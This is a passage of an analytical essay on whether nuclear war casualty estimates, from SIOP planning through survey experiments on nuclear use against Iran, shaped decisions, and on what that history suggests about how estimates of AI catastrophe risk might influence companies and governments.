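| Nuclear winter, from 1983 | Governments and the public | Plans and forces | No known change to a plan | Weak |
| AI probabilities, 2023–2026 | Anyone interested | Training, release and regulation | Reporting laws and short delays | Weak for the probabilities, better for tests and incidents |

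The evidence that estimates affected decisions is strongest for cases where an official could refuse to buy a weapon or ask for another option. Burr, for example, writes that the huge casualty estimates and the scale of the planned strikes influenced Nixon to seek alternatives. Estimates had much less effect on how many people the plans would kill. Numbness to large numbers, the way planning staffs work, secrecy and rivalry could each help explain the difference.

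### Numbness to large numbers

John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, didn't believe it when he first heard in 1955 what hydrogen bombs would do. According to Burr, officials had to brief him again before he accepted the analysis.

Even someone who accepts such a figure may feel little about it, an effect that the psychologist Paul Slovic calls psychic numbing. Slovic (2023), in *If I look at the mass I will never act*, an article that first appeared in 2007, compares feelings about deaths with the perception of light and sound. In many experiments, perceived strength grows more slowly than physical strength:

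perceived strength = (physical strength)^β, with β usually less than 1

Some studies of brightness put β at 0.5. If feelings about deaths followed the same rule, a plan that killed 54 million people would feel about 71 percent as bad as one that killed 108 million. An official who halved the toll of SIOP-62 would feel that he had removed only about 29 percent of the harm.

In one experiment Slovic describes, people decided how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when 15,000 people were at risk and 100,000 when 290,000 were, so the same grant had to save 11 times as many people in the larger group. In another experiment, people gave far more money to individual sick children than to a group of eight. That result is less certain, because a later replication of a similar experiment with more than 1,800 Americans found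 no difference between one child and eight.

### The experiment with Iran

In 2015, the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino surveyed a representative sample of Americans to test how they weigh casualty estimates in a war. *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017) reports the results. The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2017) describes the mock news story that participants read. In it, Iran attacks an American aircraft carrier and kills 2,403 people, the same number as died at Pearl Harbor. The United States invades, loses 10,000 soldiers and reaches a stalemate. The president can push on to Tehran, which is expected to kill 20,000 Americans, or bomb the city of Mashhad, deliberately killing civilians to shock Iran into surrendering.

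Each group read about a different bombing. Of those offered a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, 55.6 percent preferred it to continuing the invasion. The share was 47.7 percent when the nuclear strike would kill two million, and 67 percent when conventional bombs would kill 100,000. Sagan and Valentino also asked whether people would approve if the president ordered the strike, whatever their own preference. About 60 percent approved of the nuclear strike at either death toll.

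Multiplying the deaths by 20 lowered the preference for a nuclear strike by about eight percentage points and had almost no effect on approval. Sagan told Stanford News (2017) that Americans' support for protecting civilians was "shallow and easily overcome by the pressures of war".

Other researchers found less support for the strike. Slovic, Mertz and colleagues (2020), in *Virtuous violence from the war room to death row*, gave the same story to 444 Americans recruited online. Approval was 34.5 percent at 100,000 deaths and 33.9 percent at two million, so the death toll again made little difference. Carpenter and Montgomery (2020), in *The Stopping Power of Norms*, repeated one of the original questions with variations. They concluded that Americans strongly believe targeting civilians is wrong, and that a majority would probably oppose it in a real war.

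Slovic and others returned to the scenario in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), with 2,957 participants, and varied the number of American soldiers who would die if the ground war continued. When the story did not mention American losses, 13.8 percent preferred the strike that would kill 100,000 Iranians, compared with half at 40,000 American deaths. Support for the strike that would kill two million rose from 14.8 to 35.9 percent. Below 8,000 American deaths, it made little difference which strike people were offered.

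These people were partly numb to Iranian deaths but responded strongly to American ones. McNamara made the same distinction when he called tens of millions of American deaths unacceptable but wanted forces that could kill even more people in the Soviet Union. Whose deaths they were mattered more than numbness to large numbers, which can't explain the difference because both numbers are enormous.

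Several leaders were not numb at all. Kennedy was dismayed and Brezhnev reportedly trembled, yet the plans remained.

### When a smaller strike looks like a bargain

*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* also describes a second stage of the experiment, which is relevant to the long search for smaller attacks. People who had chosen between the ground war and the strike that would kill two million then received a third option, the strike that would kill 100,000. Support for using a nuclear weapon rose from 27.6 to 40.0 percent. Only 5.1 percent still wanted the larger strike, but 169 people who had preferred the ground war switched to the smaller strike, which one participant called "kind of like a bargain".

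Suppose, for illustration, that these percentages were the chances of a president ordering each strike. With only the larger strike available, the expected toll is:

0.276 × 2 million = 552,000

With both available, it is:

0.349 × 100,000 + 0.051 × 2 million ≈ 137,000

The smaller option saves lives on average, as Kaysen and Kissinger hoped, even though it makes nuclear use more likely. But if either strike also had more than about a 4 percent chance of leading to a wider war that killed another 80 million people, the smaller option would result in more deaths on average, because it would make leaders more willing to use nuclear weapons. Lord's staff had warned Kissinger about this kind of overconfidence in 1973.

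The experiment is better evidence about how a choice of options can affect judgment than about what any leader would do, because the survey participants were not presidents and knew that nobody would die.

### Deaths as a by-product of planning

War planners' damage goals did not include deaths, so they could produce a plan as deadly as SIOP-62 without being numb to the toll. If a president told them that the toll horrified him, they could sympathize and still have no reason to change the plan. A limit of, say, 50 million deaths would have forced them to remove targets, use smaller weapons or accept less damage.

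The treatment of fallout supports this explanation. The planners of SIOP-63 changed their weapons to get closer to the Joint Chiefs' radiation limits for friendly countries, but nobody set a similar limit for Soviet civilians. Schlesinger's 1974 rule about targets near cities also gave planners something to measure, whereas the declassified text of Carter's instruction to limit harm to the population contains no number. Eden's account of how planners left fire damage out of their estimates also fits this explanation.

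The planners' reliance on damage goals explains why a president's dismay was not enough to change the plan, but not why presidents set no limit on deaths when they had the authority to do so. Some may have believed that the horror of the plan kept the peace. Ellsberg says one reason Eisenhower allowed only one plan for fighting the Soviet Union was to save money.

### Secrecy

Secrecy kept the figures from many people who might have asked for a limit. Ellsberg recalls that scores or even hundreds of people would normally see a document marked "Top Secret—Sensitive", but usually only a handful saw one also marked "For the President's Eyes Only". In 1958, Gerard Smith was able to object to the projected deaths in neutral countries because he had been in the room.

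The secrecy continues. Burr reports that almost all American estimates from the 1980s or later are unavailable, and that it isn't clear whether the government still makes them.

The figures that became public give a rough test of what openness could have achieved. The 1959 civil defense estimate did not make the next year's war plan less deadly, and the senators who got the limited-war estimate corrected in 1975 did not change the policy.

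In both cases the public figures were for American deaths. Voters might have objected more if they had known how many people American forces would kill, but the survey experiments give some reason for doubt. *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, describes a further study in which Sagan and Valentino gave Americans both the arguments for using nuclear weapons and the arguments against, as people would hear them in a real debate. The opposing arguments largely canceled each other out, and moral and legal objections had little effect. The exception was a warning that American use would set a precedent and encourage others to attack the United States or its allies, which continued to reduce support even after people heard the other side.

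Ellsberg wants Congress to investigate how many cities would burn and how many people would die under each option in the war plan. The 1975 correction suggests that hearings could produce better numbers, but Congress would probably have to attach conditions to funding to change the plan.

### Rivalry

Rivalry could make restraint look dangerous to each side, however high the casualty estimates were. Danilevich told Hines and colleagues that the General Staff was extremely unsettled when the United States deployed missiles with several independently aimed warheads in the early 1970s. Fear of falling behind spurred rapid Soviet missile development. At the same time, he said, the Soviet military tried to convince American planners that its technology was more advanced than it was. If the deception worked, it would have strengthened the American case for building more weapons.

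This explains the size of the two arsenals better than it explains the excess in the plans. The rivalry gave American planners more weapons to assign, but the United States set the rules for assigning them. Because SIOP-62 was secret, planners could have assigned two weapons to a factory instead of three, or taken a city off the target list, without Soviet leaders knowing or feeling safer.

One rival's restraint could also encourage restraint in the other. Danilevich said the General Staff came to expect that a war might remain conventional largely because NATO had become much more cautious about nuclear weapons in its exercises. Soviet officers could observe those exercises, but they would not have learned of a quiet change to the SIOP.

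### Ellsberg, Tannenwald and Bundy

In Ellsberg's account, the estimates exposed a plan that nobody stopped, and he finds no evidence that any later president refused the risk Eisenhower and Kennedy had accepted. He also argues that a president's horror offered less protection than it seemed to, because by 1958 Eisenhower had secretly authorized regional commanders to use nuclear weapons in a crisis if they could not reach Washington or the president was incapacitated. The commander in the Pacific had given similar authority to his subordinates, and communications between Washington and his headquarters in Hawaii failed, on average, once a day.

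The absence of a nuclear war is harder for Ellsberg to explain. He calls it "miraculous", which leaves a great deal to luck.

In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald offers another explanation, arguing that revulsion at nuclear weapons grew into a lasting norm that made their use seem illegitimate as well as unwise. She compares American decisions about Japan in 1945, Korea, Vietnam and the Gulf War of 1991. North Korea, North Vietnam and Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so fear of retaliation explains American restraint in those wars less well than it does in Berlin. In 1953 Eisenhower and Dulles agreed that the taboo would somehow have to be destroyed, which suggests that they felt pressure from it.

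In Tannenwald's account, the norm against using nuclear weapons grew from the memory of Hiroshima, the work of antinuclear movements and diplomacy at the United Nations, and secret death estimates played little part. If she is right, photographs and survivors' stories restrained leaders more than the Joint Chiefs' graphs did.

Sagan and Valentino challenge the idea that the public shares this norm. *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?* repeats their conclusion that most Americans "do not consider the first use of nuclear weapons a taboo" when provoked and when soldiers' lives are at stake. Tannenwald's evidence, however, comes mainly from leaders, who may feel a norm more strongly than the public because they would bear responsibility for breaking it. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* attributes restraint in Korea and Vietnam to a mix of the memory of Hiroshima and Nagasaki,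 fear of escalation with the Soviet Union and China, concern for America's reputation, and worry about appearing racist by bombing another Asian population.

McGeorge Bundy believed that political leaders needed much less information than the estimates provided. In his 1969 article *To Cap the Volcano*, he wrote that real political leaders would regard a decision that brought even one hydrogen bomb down on one of their own cities as "a catastrophic blunder". He contrasted them with analysts who calculated "acceptable" losses in the tens of millions. If losing one city is already unacceptable to a leader, raising the estimate from 50 million to 90 million deaths adds little to the reasons for avoiding war.

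Bundy's argument fits Kennedy's behavior over Berlin, where the president could see the danger without a precise total. It is weaker when a leader believes an attack is already coming. He must then compare two disasters, and the number who would die in each matters again. That comparison helped persuade Kennedy in 1963 that preemption no longer offered an advantage. Bundy also assumed that political leaders would make the decision, though Ellsberg had told him in January 1961 about the authority commanders held.

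Bundy probably explains the superpowers' caution toward each other better than Tannenwald does, because each side could destroy the other's cities. Tannenwald's argument is more useful for explaining restraint in wars against countries that could not retaliate. Neither contradicts Ellsberg about the plans, since leaders can be unwilling to start a nuclear war and still leave a terrible plan in place.

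### What carries over to AI

Estimates of AI catastrophe are less likely to influence decisions than nuclear casualty estimates were, for several reasons. A president who found the Joint Chiefs' estimate unbearable could decide never to order a nuclear attack. An AI catastrophe would most likely be unintended, so no single order would start it, and an executive can't know in advance which training run or release would cause it. Bundy's test, that one bomb on one city is too many, has no obvious equivalent for AI. People also dispute the probability of an AI catastrophe, so anyone who dislikes an estimate of 10 percent can find a respectable forecaster who gives a fraction of 1 percent.

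Estimates of AI catastrophe may influence decisions more than nuclear casualty estimates did, because an AI catastrophe could kill the executives, legislators and voters who hear the estimates, along with their families. American nuclear planners were mainly calculating the deaths of foreigners. In the nuclear cases, expected harm to one's own side had the clearest effects. Even Castro reportedly changed his position because of what fallout would do to Cuba. But AI has not yet caused a disaster like Hiroshima, and if Tannenwald is right about the power of remembered suffering, a percentage will have much less effect than such a memory would.

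How much an estimate influences decisions also depends on the technology's purpose. Nuclear arsenals were meant to frighten the enemy, so a high estimated death toll could reassure the officers who read it. A company gets no such protection from the risk that its product will kill its customers. Customers and investors have good reason to want that risk reduced, so a high estimate should have more influence. This contrast is weaker for military AI, and even in a commercial product, an alarming ability can serve as advertising for the model's power.

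Public estimates have an advantage over secret ones because legislators and employees can use them to question a company. But public estimates also draw immediate counterarguments, and in Sagan and Valentino's study most messages had little lasting effect when that happened. Outsiders also usually cannot examine the strongest models inside the companies, so they may know the published probabilities but be unable to judge the evidence behind them.

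The war planners' record suggests that an estimate is most useful when someone turns it into a limit. Staff at an AI company can follow a safety framework based on capability tests without asking whether the total risk is too high, much as the SIOP's planners could meet their damage goals without asking whether the plan would kill too many people.

Competition makes it hard for a company to set a strict limit alone. Executives often defend the risk they take by pointing to a less careful rival, and comparison with something worse can make a dangerous choice look reasonable, as it did for many people in the Iran experiment. But a government can impose the same limit on every company in its territory, while no authority could impose one on the United States and the Soviet Union. Estimates are therefore more likely to influence national law than to persuade one company to stop.

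The United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's missile silos by satellite, which let them check compliance with some arms limits. Governments would find it harder to verify what a rival's AI researchers were doing inside a data center. Without that verification, each government could again treat a frightening estimate as a reason to stay ahead.
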